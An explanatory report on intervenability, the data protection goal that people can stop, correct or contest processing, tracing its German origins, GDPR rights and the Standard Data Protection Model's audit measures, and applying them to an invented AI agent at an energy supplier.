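# From data protection to AI agents: turning the goal of intervenability into control requirements

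## What is intervenability, and what does it have to do with AI agents?

Intervenability is the data protection goal that people can effectively intervene in how an organisation handles personal data, by stopping the processing, correcting the data or contesting the outcome. AI agents are systems in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools, often with stored memory. The idea of intervenability is older than today's agents, but they now read personal data and act on it, sometimes before any person has looked at the case.

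In an invented example, an energy supplier runs an agent that reads customers' emails, queries billing records and keeps notes on each customer. The agent also grants or refuses payment plans and refers debts to an outside collection agency. One customer, who owes nothing yet, writes to ask to spread a large winter bill over several months. The agent has wrongly recorded her as in arrears. It refuses the plan and starts to refer her to the collection agency.

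She needs someone to halt the referral, correct the record and reconsider the refusal, and each requires something different. The referral has to be halted quickly, because halting it achieves little once the file has reached the agency. To correct the record, the supplier has to find every place where the false entry is stored. Reconsidering the refusal takes a person at the supplier who can look at the case and has the authority to change the decision.

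### Who intervenes

In the talk *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, the German regulator Hansen (2015) defined intervenability as the possibility of stepping into any "ongoing or planned privacy-relevant data processing". The word "planned" matters for the customer because it extends the definition to a referral that the agent has queued for tonight, as well as one already under way. Hansen named three parties who may need to step in: the data subject (the person whom the data are about), the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) and the supervisory authority that enforces the law. Hansen left open two questions written beside the definition, "Always?" and "How quickly?"

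Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014), writing for the EU's network and information security agency ENISA, argued that controllers, like customers, need to be able to intervene, because they have to keep control of their contractors and their own IT systems and be able to stop the processing at any time. They described the purpose of intervenability as corrective measures and counterbalances, given what they saw as a massive imbalance of power between organisations that process data and the individuals concerned. A supervisory authority intervenes by issuing orders, for example requiring a controller to limit what it does with certain data.

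In practice, the other two parties mostly have to act through the controller. The customer cannot change anything on the supplier's servers, and an authority's order changes nothing until someone at the supplier carries it out. The German authorities' definition reflects this. *SDM Methode*, the handbook of the Standard Data Protection Model that they use to turn legal requirements into measures, requires the controller to grant people's rights promptly and effectively. To do that, carry out official orders and repair data breaches, the controller must be able to intervene in the processing at any time, from collecting the data to deleting them.

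The means of intervention can be ordinary. Hansen's list included stop buttons, help desks and the manual override of automated decisions. Some interventions have drawbacks. Hansen gave the example of a home fitted with sensors and cameras so that a monitoring service can respond if the resident falls. The system had no off switch, for liability reasons. Turning the cameras off for a while would have given residents, guests and carers more privacy, but it would also have shifted responsibility for an unnoticed fall. The energy supplier faces a milder version of the same problem. If it pauses every referral as soon as a customer disputes a bill, it protects the customer with the false entry but also gives extra time to people who do not want to pay.

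### Roles and rights under the GDPR

The legal duties behind the goal come mainly from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The note that the customer is in arrears is personal data even though it is false.

In the example, the customer is the data subject and the energy supplier is the controller. A company that hosts the AI model and handles customer data only on the supplier's behalf is a processor. The collection agency is a recipient of the data, and probably also a controller if it decides for itself how to pursue debtors. The agent has none of these roles. CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital policy, noted in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) that an AI system has no legal personality and that someone must still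 be identifiable as the controller. The supplier therefore cannot answer a complaint by blaming its software.

Articles 15 to 22 contain most of the rights that intervenability is meant to make usable. The right to withdraw consent is in Article 7.

| Provision | What it gives the data subject | In the customer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7(3), withdrawal of consent | To withdraw consent at any time, as easily as giving it | Matters only where the supplier relies on consent, say for notes about illness in the household |
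| Article 15, access | To learn whether a controller holds data about them, and to get a copy | She finds the false entry |
| Article 16, rectification | To have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed | The supplier removes the arrears from her record |
| Article 17, erasure | To have data deleted on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing | The supplier deletes notes it no longer needs |
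| Article 18, restriction | To have data stored but otherwise barely used, for instance during a dispute over accuracy | The supplier sets the entry aside while it checks |
| Article 19, notification | To have recipients told of a correction, erasure or restriction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The collection agency hears that the entry was wrong |
| Article 20, portability | To receive data they provided in machine-readable form, where processing is automated and rests on consent or contract | She takes her data to a new supplier |
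| Article 21, objection | To object to direct marketing, and to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests | She can stop marketing, but billing probably rests on her contract |
| Article 22, automated decisions | Not to be subject, with exceptions, to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | If the refusal counts as one, she can ask for a person to review it |

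Two of her needs match an article fairly well. Article 16 covers the record, and Article 22 may cover the refusal, though it is not obvious that refusing a payment plan is a significant enough decision or that the agent made it alone.

Halting the referral is harder to match to a GDPR right, because no article lets her stop a running agent. Article 18 comes closest. If she disputes the accuracy of the entry, the supplier has to restrict its use while it checks. But the GDPR still permits some uses of restricted data, including the pursuit of legal claims, and a supplier could argue that collecting a debt counts as pursuing one. It would be odd if this exception let a supplier send a disputed debt to collectors, but the wording does not obviously rule it out.

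The deadlines are also long compared with the speed at which an agent can act. A controller must tell the person what it has done about a request without undue delay and within one month, which it can extend by two further months for complex or numerous requests. The agent may need only a few seconds to refer the customer to debt collectors. If the supplier answered her on day thirty, it could argue that it had met the deadline, even though she had been dealing with debt collectors for four weeks.

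The GDPR's text may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position and wanted to keep the current definition of personal data. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position.

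### Where someone might need to step in

To see what a right such as rectification demands of an agent, it helps to follow the customer's email through one.

The email first reaches a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The supplier probably rents the model from another company. Along with the email, the model receives the notes on the customer and the supplier's standing instructions, for example to refuse a plan to anyone who is two months behind. CIANum calls this material the context. It consists of the history of the exchange, the instructions and the dealings with other agents and services, and the system discards it when the task ends.

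An error at this stage can have two sources. The model may have misread something, in which case the supplier can rarely repair the model but can replace it or send such cases to staff. Or the model may have correctly followed a bad instruction. The supplier can then fix this customer's record, but the next customer will get the same refusal until somebody rewrites the instruction.

So far nothing has happened outside the system. The model can only produce text, and it affects the world by requesting a tool, a function that the surrounding software runs for it. One tool looks up a bill, another sends an email, and a third submits a referral to the collection agency. Tools are a useful place to intervene because someone can switch off the referral tool and still let the agent answer questions about meter readings.

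Each tool also needs credentials, the keys and passwords that let the agent use the billing system or the agency's website. The supplier can revoke them from outside, which may work even if the agent's own software has stopped responding. It helps if the agent has its own login, because revoking one it shares with the billing department also locks out the staff. Neither measure can recall a referral that has already gone out.

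The customer's false entry is most likely to survive in the agent's memory. Unlike the context, memory persists from one task to the next, and the system can add to it automatically. CIANum gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent and then has no easy way to tell whether the agent's memory still holds what was in it. Similarly, after a clerk corrects the energy customer's billing record, everyone could consider the matter closed while a note in memory still records her as in arrears. The agent would then read that note the next time she writes.

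Many agents also hand parts of a job to sub-agents. CIANum describes a typical design in which a main agent coordinates specialised ones, each with its own context and memory, and sometimes with a shared memory. Outdated or contradictory information can then spread between them. If a sub-agent prepares the debt file, stopping the main agent may not stop the sub-agent, and correcting the main agent's notes may not correct the file. CIANum notes that a person trying to exercise her rights may not know which agent collected the information, where it is now, whether it has gone to another component, or which organisation to ask.

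CIANum focuses mostly on the agent's user and proposes, among other things, an emergency stop that the user controls. The energy customer has less control, because the supplier operates the agent and all she did was send an email. She has no settings page or list of stored memories, and someone at the supplier who may never have heard of her would control any emergency stop. This is a good reason to start from data protection law when thinking about control over agents, since it gives rights to the person the data are about, whoever operates the software.

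### The question, and how far the law reaches

CIANum says that the GDPR applies in full to AI agents, and it would like guidance written specifically for them. The customer's rights are therefore fairly clear. It is less clear whether anyone could establish, before or after a complaint, that the supplier's agent is built and run so that she can use those rights. A privacy policy line saying that customers may contact the supplier at any time would not establish this.

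German authorities have spent years turning intervenability into measures that an auditor can look for. The question is which of those measures could become checkable obligations for deployed AI agents. Each obligation would state who must do what, what triggers it, the deadline, the evidence required and how compliance is tested. The EU AI Act also has rules on human oversight, but data protection law has the longest practice of auditing for intervenability.

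There are reasons to doubt that much of it will carry over. Writing about ordinary software in 2015, Hansen gave several reasons why privacy engineers had neglected intervenability compared with goals such as data minimisation. It is hard to formalise and measure, and the IT system alone often cannot provide it. It needs a running system with clear responsibilities, so you can learn little from a prototype, and it is an ongoing process with no single fixed solution. Agents probably make measurement harder, because nobody fixes the sequence of steps in advance. They may also make actions easier to record or block, because the surrounding software can do both where every action passes through a tool call.

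Data protection law applies only to agents that process personal data. The same energy supplier might run a second agent that forecasts wind output from weather readings and uses the forecasts to buy electricity. That agent could lose the company a lot of money overnight, but the GDPR would not apply because there is no data subject. The regulation exempts individuals, but not companies, who process data for purely personal or household purposes, such as someone using an agent to sort private photographs. It also does not cover police and prosecutors acting against crime.

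The goal of intervenability covers somewhat more data than data protection law does. Hansen defines it in terms of "privacy-relevant" data, a term that Danezis and colleagues use for personal data and other data that could harm a group or help someone link records to a person. Wind forecasts still fall outside that definition, so any duty on the supplier to be able to stop its trading agent has to come from another law or a contract.

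## Where did the goal come from?

Intervenability started as an addition to the three classic goals of information security. Confidentiality means nobody can access data or systems without authorisation. Integrity means nobody can alter them without authorisation or without someone noticing, and availability means they are there when needed. Security specialists call these goals the CIA triad and have used them since the early 1980s. In *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems*, Zwingelberg and Hansen (2012) noted that the triad had survived decades of debate about whether to change or extend it.

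The energy supplier in the earlier example could meet all three goals and still wrong its customer. It could encrypt her record, keep backups and use a hash value (a fingerprint that changes whenever the data change) to detect tampering. These measures would keep the note that she is in arrears secret, available and intact, even though the note is false.

Rost (2010) argued in *Die Neuen Schutzziele* that this is because security primarily protects the organisation, while data protection primarily protects the people affected by the organisation's activities. Rost worked at ULD, the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which had about 40 staff and produced much of the early work on the new goals.

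The usual ways of handling risk also favour the organisation over the person affected. Hansen (2015), in *Protection Goals for Privacy Auditing and Privacy Engineering*, listed four (avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it) and asked whether they suit the violation of a basic right. If the supplier wrongly refers a customer to debt collectors, insurance can cover the supplier's costs, but the customer still has to deal with the collectors.

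Security experts had already tried to address privacy in 1999, when the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, gained a privacy class with four properties: anonymity, pseudonymity, unlinkability and unobservability. Zwingelberg and Hansen judged that the class never reached the standing of the triad. The class would not have helped the energy customer, because all four properties limit what others can learn about a person. Her supplier has to know who she is, and her problem is that she cannot change its records about her.

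### Three new goals

The laws of seven German states, including Berlin and Saxony, already used identical wording that added authenticity, auditability and transparency to the triad. Rost thought the list was badly built because authenticity was a kind of integrity and auditability a kind of transparency. He also objected that no rule settled when the list was complete, so anonymity or findability could be added too.

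Rost arranged the goals in opposing pairs, developing an article he wrote with the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann in 2009. Confidentiality conflicts with availability, since one means keeping people out and the other means letting them in. He paired transparency, the ability to follow and check what happens to data, with unlinkability, which keeps data collected for one purpose from being combined with data collected for another. He then set intervenability against the remaining goal, integrity.

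Rost proposed practical measures for intervenability. People should have a single point of contact where they can make a request and follow its progress. Cases should be separable, so that the supplier could freeze one customer's referral without disturbing everyone's billing. Consent should be specific and should expire. In principle, the person affected, or a representative, should be able to view, correct, block and delete the data.

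Rost was worried about enforcement. He quoted an official in North Rhine-Westphalia whose authority had two to two and a half posts for checking how employers monitor staff, across 700,000 companies and every public body in the state. The official estimated that a company would be inspected about once in a thousand years. Rost therefore wanted goals that outsiders could test, with much of the testing automated.

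In March 2010, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection commissioners (Konferenz der Datenschutzbeauftragten des Bundes und der Länder) took up all six goals in a reform paper, *Ein modernes Datenschutzrecht für das 21. Jahrhundert* (2010). The federal data protection act still had an annex of required measures from the mainframe era, known as the "ten commandments". The commissioners wanted to replace it with technology-independent goals, so that only the measures would need updating. They described intervenability in half a line, as the technical design of procedures for exercising data subjects' rights.

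Schleswig-Holstein adopted the list, although the federal parliament did not. The state's new data protection act took effect at the beginning of 2012, according to ULD's *Vorstellungen und Erwartungen an die Politik* (2012). The act required measures to secure all six goals. It defined intervenability much as Rost had, requiring procedures to be designed so that people can effectively exercise their rights. It bound only state and local public bodies, so it would not have applied to a private energy supplier.

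Meanwhile ULD's staff were trying to interest people outside Germany in the six goals. In *Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals*, Rost and Bock (2011) proposed merging the goals with privacy by design, the Canadian privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian's approach of building privacy into systems from the start. They argued that the goals fitted well with established methods of risk analysis.

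The meaning of intervenability widened over time. In 2010 Rost and the commissioners tied it to the data subject's rights. Two years later Zwingelberg and Hansen extended it to every party involved in the processing, including a controller that needs to stop a running process to prevent harm or to investigate. The wider meaning suits the energy customer better because it covers halting the referral. It is probably also harder to check, because an auditor can compare a procedure with the text of a right but has no such text for a general ability to step in.

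Zwingelberg and Hansen applied the goals to electronic identity cards, following a card's life from testing to replacement. Revoking a card is itself an intervention, and the requirements depend on who does it. A holder who has lost the card needs a quick way to block it, such as a secret code, and someone to ask for help. If another party can revoke the card, the holder needs a way to find out whether the revocation was wrong and have it corrected.

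### Integrity against intervenability

*Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, Jensen and Rost, 2015) draws the six goals as a six-pointed star with three axes and describes each axis by its extremes.

| Axis | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and availability | Nobody has access to the data or services | Everybody has full access |
| Integrity and intervenability | Nothing changes, and whoever runs the processing defines it | Anything can change, and the individual defines it |
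| Unlinkability and transparency | No data can be linked, and the process stays undisclosed | All data can be linked, and the process is fully disclosed |

Zwingelberg and Hansen illustrate the middle row with an archive. If the archive has to be complete, nobody may tamper with it, but then nobody can erase an entry that should never have been there. Similarly, the energy supplier's auditors want a ledger that nobody can secretly rewrite, while the customer wants the false arrears removed. Bookkeepers usually add a correcting entry and leave the old one visible. This preserves the record of changes, but anyone who reads only the old entry will still think she owed money.

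Their other example is an electronic identity card that proves the holder's real name and address. Many online services ask for more personal data than they need, and users have learned to protect themselves by typing in false details. The card takes that option away, so better integrity removes a form of intervention, though an unofficial one. Germany dealt with this by regulating the services, which can read the card only with a certificate they get after a public authority has checked that they need the data.

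Integrity and intervenability are less opposed than the star suggests. Hansen and colleagues define integrity as protection against unauthorised or undetected changes, so a correction that the right person approves and the system logs does not violate it. Much of the conflict is therefore about who may authorise a change. Rost (2018), introducing a journal issue on the goals, reports that Jensen came to a similar view and concluded that authorisation is central to enforcing data protection effectively. Some real conflicts remain, for example where a system stores records in a form that nobody can alter. AI agents create further conflicts, which matter when writing obligations for them.

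### What could engineers build?

The ENISA report by Danezis and colleagues covers intervenability techniques in less than a page, after several pages on transparency. Most of the examples on that page are things people do, such as giving or withdrawing consent, having data corrected or erased, ending a contract, switching a component off, complaining, calling in an authority or going to court. Elsewhere the report adds mechanisms for organisations to provide, including stop procedures, manual overrides and a switch to a setting without a personal profile.

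Danezis and colleagues acknowledged that intervenability techniques often cannot be implemented "solely on a technical level", because courts and other democratic institutions do much of the work. The only research tool they named in their section on these techniques was the Data Track, which records what users have disclosed and to whom, and helps them request corrections and deletions. Users can use it to access the data a recipient holds only if the recipient offers access. They noted that intervention mechanisms in general often need the service provider's cooperation.

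Meis and Heisel, of the University of Duisburg-Essen, made a more systematic attempt in *Understanding the Privacy Goal Intervenability*, presented at the TrustBus conference in 2016. They drew 18 requirements for intervenability from the international privacy standard ISO/IEC 29100 and the draft GDPR. They added seven for transparency, reasoning that people cannot use an option they do not know about.

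They then gave each intervenability requirement a type (how someone intervenes) and an effect (what has to happen as a result). Data subjects have seven ways to intervene, including withdrawing consent, objecting and challenging the accuracy of data. Authorities have four: they can order rectification, order erasure, ban processing, or suspend data flows to recipients abroad. A table lists the effects each intervention can have. Withdrawing consent, for example, can lead to no processing, restricted processing or erasure. Every requirement for data subjects also includes a duty to tell the person how the request is going or why it was refused.

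This taxonomy is much closer to something an engineer could test than a general definition is, but it has gaps where the energy customer needs help. In the table, a challenge to accuracy can lead to correction, amendment or erasure, but not to restriction, which Article 18 of the final GDPR allows. Nothing would therefore hold up the referral while the supplier checks. The taxonomy also has no entry for contesting an automated decision or for a controller that wants to stop its own system, though Zwingelberg and Hansen had counted both as intervenability.

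To check whether their taxonomy was complete, Meis and Heisel reviewed the literature and found 33 relevant papers. They could place every intervention concept from these papers in the taxonomy. None of the papers mentioned that people should be told how their requests are progressing, and few considered what authorities can do. The review supports the claim that the taxonomy covers what researchers had written about, but it does not show that a developer could use it. Meis and Heisel left open how to derive requirements for a particular piece of software.

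In the United States, the nearest equivalent to intervenability is manageability, one of three privacy engineering objectives that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out in *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (2017). Manageability means being able to administer personal information in fine detail, including altering it, deleting it and disclosing only selected parts. The other two objectives, predictability and disassociability, roughly match transparency and unlinkability.

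NIST stated explicitly that manageability gives individuals no general right to control their information. For example, letting people edit their own records in a fraud detection system might be a bad idea, but staff with the right privileges could still make corrections. A supplier whose clerks can edit any field in a customer's record therefore has a manageable system even if nobody ever answers the customer's emails, whereas intervenability requires somebody to answer. Manageability is also about data, and barely covers halting a process or reversing a decision. But it is easier to test, since a tester can try to change one field and see what happens.

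### What reached the GDPR?

The word "intervenability" does not appear in the GDPR. Article 32 names confidentiality, integrity and availability as properties that the controller's systems must have. Of the three newer goals, only transparency appears by name, as a principle in Article 5. Unlinkability has to be inferred from other principles, mainly the limits on reusing data for new purposes and on collecting more data than necessary.

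Much of the substance of intervenability did get into the GDPR. Articles 15 to 22 set out people's rights, and Article 12 requires the controller to make those rights easier to use. Article 22 even uses the words "human intervention", and Article 58 lets authorities order corrections or ban processing. The commissioners had complained in 2010 that people could consent electronically but then had to object to advertising by some other route. Article 7's rule on withdrawing consent partly addresses that complaint.

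The draft regulation that Danezis and colleagues worked with in 2014 included a principle called "effectiveness", which would have required controllers to process data in a way that effectively lets people exercise their rights. This is nearly the definition of intervenability in Schleswig-Holstein's act, but the final regulation's list of principles leaves it out. Article 25 still requires controllers to design their processing to implement the data protection principles effectively and protect people's rights.

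The GDPR also does not say in general terms that a controller must be able to stop its processing at any time. One can infer a similar requirement from an authority's power to ban processing, since a controller that cannot stop cannot obey the ban. The German authorities had to make many such inferences when they built the Standard Data Protection Model on the six goals. Rost reports that Eva Schlehahn, writing in the same 2018 journal issue, found a basis for the model in both the GDPR and the EU directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice.

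## How did German authorities turn the goal into measures?

The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the conference of federal and state authorities that had asked for the six goals in 2010, publishes a handbook called the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM). The SDM collects the GDPR's practical duties, sorts them under protection goals and lists measures for each goal, so that an auditor knows what to look for.

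The model took several years to reach a stable form. Rost (2025) dates the first version to 2015 in *Wie viel IT-Grundschutz „steckt“ im SDM?*, while DataGuidance's legal research note *Germany* gives 2016. Version 1.1, the DSK's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2018), dropped the references to older German law a month before the GDPR began to apply, but was still labelled "trial version" on its cover. Version 2.0 (November 2019) added chapters on managing consent, carrying out authorities' orders and repeating the checks. Version 3.0 (2022) added more detailed ways to break down a processing activity.

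Version 3.1 of the DSK's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2024) dates from 14 May 2024 and mainly added a chapter on the equipment organisations use. Rost, who heads the group that edits the model, lists a version 3.1a for 2025 and the start of a modernisation. Version 3.1a is probably a light revision, because a passage he cites from it has nearly the same wording as in 3.1 and is on the same page.

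### From articles to requirements

Part B of the handbook extracts requirements from the GDPR. According to the DSK, this takes work because the duties are scattered across the regulation and some are much more concrete than others. Purpose limitation is already a requirement, but human intervention in Article 22 is only a right, so the DSK has to work out what a system needs to provide it. It concludes that someone must be able to step into the process manually and correct the individual decision.

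The result is 25 requirements. Part C assigns nearly all of them to seven goals, the six from 2010 plus data minimisation. Intervenability receives eleven, more than any other goal, followed by integrity with six.

| Requirement | Source in the GDPR | What the controller must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying applicants | Article 12(6) | Confirm who is making a request |
| Helping people use their rights | Article 12(2) | Accept and examine every request |
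| Rectification | Articles 5 and 16 | Correct wrong data in practice, without undue delay |
| Erasure | Article 17 | Delete data so that nobody can process them any more |
| Restriction | Article 18 | Mark data in a way that technically limits their use |
| Portability | Article 20 | Hand over data in a common, machine-readable format |
| Intervention in automated decisions | Article 22(3) | Step in by hand and correct a single decision |
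| Privacy-friendly defaults | Article 25(2) | Process only what is necessary unless the person chooses more or the case requires it |
| Remedying breaches | Articles 33 and 34 | Repair a breach and soften its effects |
| Consent management | Article 7 | Stop the processing when someone withdraws consent |
| Carrying out authorities' orders | Article 58 | Limit the processing, or suspend transfers outside the EU |

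For restriction, the DSK requires a technical measure that limits what anyone can do with the data. The supplier has not restricted the data if a clerk types "disputed" next to the energy customer's arrears but the agent can still read the entry and act on it.

The requirement about authorities' orders is much vaguer. An authority might limit which data a controller uses, why, where, for how long or how many people have access. Because the possible orders vary so much, the DSK concluded that it could only require in general terms that the controller be able to comply. The DSK is more specific about orders to suspend transfers abroad. The supplier has to know where the recipients of its data are and be able to control transfers by country, which could be awkward if it rents its language model from a company outside the EU.

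The DSK's definition of intervenability includes the right to object, but Part B has no separate requirement for it. It also has none for the Article 19 duty to tell recipients about a correction. Both fall under the general requirement to help people use their rights, but that gives an auditor less to check against. The Article 19 duty matters for the energy customer because the collection agency may already hold the false entry.

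In Part C, the DSK also requires controllers to be able to intervene at any time ("jederzeit"), from collection to deletion. It derives this requirement from the duties to uphold people's rights, comply with official orders and remedy breaches. The result is close to a general duty to be able to stop processing. "At any time" means that the ability must always exist, but it doesn't limit how long an intervention may take.

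*The standard data protection model*, an English summary by the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), is narrower. It translates the goal as "possibility of intervention" and describes it only in terms of people's rights over their data. It does not mention controllers that want to stop their own systems or authorities that order them to.

### Ten measures

Part D turns the requirements into measures for three components of a processing activity: the data, the systems and services, and the processes. In the energy supplier's case, the data include the customer's billing record and the agent's notes. The systems include the agent, the rented model and the databases behind them. The process is the series of steps the supplier takes to decide on a payment plan.

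The DSK also separates three levels: the business process, the application together with the staff who use it, and the underlying infrastructure. People must be able to exercise their rights in the application and in every other IT service it relies on. A supplier that can correct data in its billing software but not in the agent's memory would therefore not meet this requirement.

So that nobody overlooks anything, the DSK combines the three levels with the seven goals and nine groups of operations, such as collecting, storing, using and passing on data. It draws the combination as a cube with 189 cells. The DSK does not expect a measure for every cell, and it allows a coarser analysis for simple processing.

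The handbook lists 65 generic measures, ten of them for intervenability. Separate documents called modules, including one on rectification, go into more detail. By Rost's count, the modules contained about 400 specific measures in 2021.

Several of the ten measures give people a way to intervene. The controller sets up a single point of contact, offers standard interfaces through which people can make and pursue claims, and checks the identity of whoever is asking. It provides an interface for retrieving their data in machine-readable form. It also lets them give consent, withdraw it and object separately for different things, and offers adjustable settings to those who use the software themselves. The energy customer would benefit from the contact point but not from the settings, because she never logs in to the agent.

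Other measures concern the controller's records. The database needs fields for blocking flags, notifications, consents, objections and counterstatements. If the billing system has nowhere to record that an entry is disputed, the agent cannot take the dispute into account. The controller must also document how it handles faults and changes.

The controller must be able to compile everything it stores about a person and correct, block or delete it consistently. Consistency is the hard part because copies remain in unexpected places. Security staff, for example, like to keep backups for a long time. Rost recommends setting backups up so that the controller can still delete individual people's data, if necessary by copying the rest to a new backup. He concedes that this can be expensive but thinks it feasible even with write-once media.

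The remaining measure is the ability to deactivate single functions without affecting the whole system. The DSK links it to restricting processing, remedying breaches and carrying out authorities' orders. Suppose an authority forbids the energy supplier to refer customers to debt collectors based on the agent's notes. If the supplier can only switch off the entire agent, it has to stop answering customers' emails to obey, and it will be tempted to delay. With a separate switch for referrals, it could obey within minutes.

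Whether this works depends on how the supplier built the system. If the same routine sends both referrals and ordinary payment reminders, nobody can switch off one without the other. An auditor could test this by turning off referrals in a test system and checking what else stops. The auditor could also check whether the agent can still reach the agency by ordinary email, and whether referrals pile up in a queue and all go out when someone turns the function back on. The DSK describes the measure in a single line, which doesn't cover any of these points or specify who may use the switch or how fast it has to work.

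The switch is also poorly suited to a single customer's case, because it stops referrals for everybody. A blocking flag on her record would work better, if the referral function checks for it.

The DSK notes which requirements each of its 65 generic measures serves, but it never lists intervention in automated decisions. It drew the measures from those that many authorities had tried out in audits over many years, and those audits probably involved few systems that made their own decisions. This is a serious omission for an agent that refuses payment plans. An auditor would know that a person must be able to correct the refusal, but would find nothing in the list on how the supplier should make that possible.

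### How risk changes the measures

The generic measures suit processing that poses a normal level of risk to the people concerned. To determine whether the risk is high, the controller does what the DSK calls a threshold analysis. The controller first checks whether the processing appears on the authorities' list of high-risk activities or among the examples in the GDPR, then checks for any of nine warning signs from European guidance. Two signs usually indicate high risk, though sometimes one is enough.

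The energy supplier's agent could show at least three signs of high risk: automated decisions with significant effects, new technology, and processing that can keep someone from using a service or contract. Its risk is therefore probably high, and if so, the supplier must also carry out a formal data protection impact assessment.

The same risk level applies to all the goals. Rost contrasts this with IT-Grundschutz, the IT security method published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). An organisation using it can rate its need for availability as normal and its need for confidentiality as very high. Under the SDM, the supplier could not decide that its agent needs strong encryption but only basic ways to step in.

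When the risk is high, the DSK recommends taking the normal measures, adding others from the catalogue and then designing some for the particular case. For example, it suggests designing a measure that releases certain operations only on request or after a check, and monitors them so that any deviation triggers a halt or a correction. An energy supplier could have a clerk approve each referral, and stop referrals automatically if the agent suddenly makes far more than usual.

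The controller can also strengthen existing measures, for instance by keeping logs on a separate server that the administrators of the main system cannot reach. Finally, it applies measures to the measures themselves. The DSK again uses the log as its example, since the log also has to be protected against tampering and unauthorized reading. One could treat the switch for referrals in the same way, by recording who uses it, limiting who can change it and testing whether it still works when the system is overloaded.

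The DSK does not allow a controller to simply accept a risk to people's rights, or transfer it to someone else, instead of protecting them. Hansen had questioned both of these common ways of handling risk. The controller may accept only the risk that remains once protection is adequate. If that risk is still high, the controller must consult the supervisory authority, and if it cannot justify the risk, it may not start the processing. The DSK acknowledges that its catalogue does not suit cases where people's lives or health are in danger, and asks for an individual assessment in those cases.

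### How does an auditor compare required with actual?

The controller has to set a target during planning so that an auditor can compare the system with it. For intervenability, the DSK asks how people can use their rights, how the controller checks that a request is legitimate, how someone can correct, delete or restrict data, and how quickly the controller must be able to do so. For example, the energy supplier might decide that its agent must stop using an entry within an hour after a customer disputes it.

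The supplier also has to decide at this stage what its systems will log. If they don't record which entries the agent reads, the auditor will have a target but no evidence of what happened.

Once the system is running, the auditor compares the logs with the targets, and the measures in place with those in the catalogue. Suppose the logs show that the agent read a disputed entry two days after the customer complained, which deviates from the supplier's own target. The DSK treats it as a separate step to determine whether such a deviation is also a legal defect, in this case probably a breach of Article 18. An authority may be able to impose a sanction for the legal defect.

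A missing measure is often easy to spot, but a controller that has replaced the catalogue's measure with a different one is harder to assess, because it has to show that the alternative works equally well. If the supplier has no blocking flag but moves disputed entries to a database that the agent cannot reach, it has a good case. Its case is weaker if it only instructs the agent to ignore them, because it would have to show that the model follows the instruction reliably.

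Management then decides what to change, and the cycle starts again. The DSK borrows this plan-do-check-act cycle from quality management. It suggests that a new system might go through the cycle once in testing, once as a pilot and once in live operation. It sets no fixed interval after that, but it wants the impact assessment reviewed when the processing changes substantially or new risks emerge. Replacing an agent's model or rewriting its standing instructions could well count as a substantial change, even if the database stays the same.

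The comparison's obvious weakness is that the controller sets many of the targets itself. A supplier that gave itself thirty days to block a disputed entry could meet its target every time and still send customers to debt collectors. The legal assessment is supposed to catch this, but the assessor would have to argue that thirty days is too slow, and the handbook gives no figure to support that.

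### What is the method's status?

The DSK says the SDM adds nothing to data protection law, which is mostly right as long as the measures are treated as examples. The GDPR requires controllers to make people's rights easier to use, but it does not require a single point of contact. A supplier with three well-run contact points could also meet the legal duty. The DSK accepts equivalent measures, so its claim holds, although an auditor with little time may simply check for each listed measure. The sentence about stepping in at any time is harder to defend. The GDPR contains each of the three duties behind it, but the ability the DSK derives from them is broader than any one of them.

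The DSK also describes the goals as "Optimierungsgebote", commands to achieve something as far as possible. This makes conflicts between goals, such as integrity and intervenability, easier to handle. It also means that the goals have no pass mark, so an auditor can check whether a blocking flag exists and works, but cannot give a system a pass or fail on intervenability.

Before anyone applies the SDM, the controller must establish that the processing has a legitimate purpose and a legal basis and is proportionate. Controls such as an off switch do not make unlawful processing lawful. Lawyers also have to determine whether a person is entitled to a particular right in a particular case. Applying the SDM therefore cannot settle whether the supplier may let an agent decide on payment plans, or whether the refusal is significant enough to fall under Article 22.

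The method is not binding. The DSK writes that authorities and controllers "can" apply it, and accepts that experienced practitioners may have good reasons to use variants. But there is some pressure to use it. Rost notes that the IT-Planungsrat, which coordinates government IT in Germany, recommended it to public administration in 2020. Under the BSI's IT-Grundschutz, organisations that do not follow the SDM should document their reasons. For a private energy supplier, the strongest incentive is probably that the authorities that wrote the method might also audit the supplier.

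Few organisations seem to use the SDM. Rost roughly estimates that a few tens of thousands do, out of about four million organisations in Germany, a total he got from an AI search engine. He also estimates that the SDM is used about one-twentieth as much as IT-Grundschutz, which by his figures would mean only around 13,000 organisations. Neither estimate is reliable, but both support his conclusion that the method is not widely used. He thinks private companies and smaller organisations mostly use it for orientation or adopt only parts of it, and he expects use to decline further if enforcement of the GDPR weakens.

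According to Rost, many practitioners regard the SDM as IT-Grundschutz with a few extra measures. He quotes the software vendor HiScout, which describes personal data as a subset of the information an organisation has to protect and suggests choosing data protection measures from existing security measures. Rost objects, as he did in 2010, that data protection and information security protect different parties, and he now calls the organisation itself the main attacker. He adds that IT-Grundschutz lacks some measures that data protection needs, such as pseudonymisation. His argument is stronger, at least in the case of the energy customer, because the supplier's ordinary operations caused the harm.

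The DSK writes that its goals can organise the GDPR's central requirements completely. Rost is more modest about the method and calls the translation between law and technology "verlustbehaftet", meaning that something is lost in both directions. The missing measure for automated decisions suggests that he is right. He also concedes that the catalogue is incomplete and that it borrows its encryption measures from IT-Grundschutz because the authorities lack the resources to write their own. As of September 2025, he considered it still unclear how the GDPR fits together with newer EU laws, including the AI Act.

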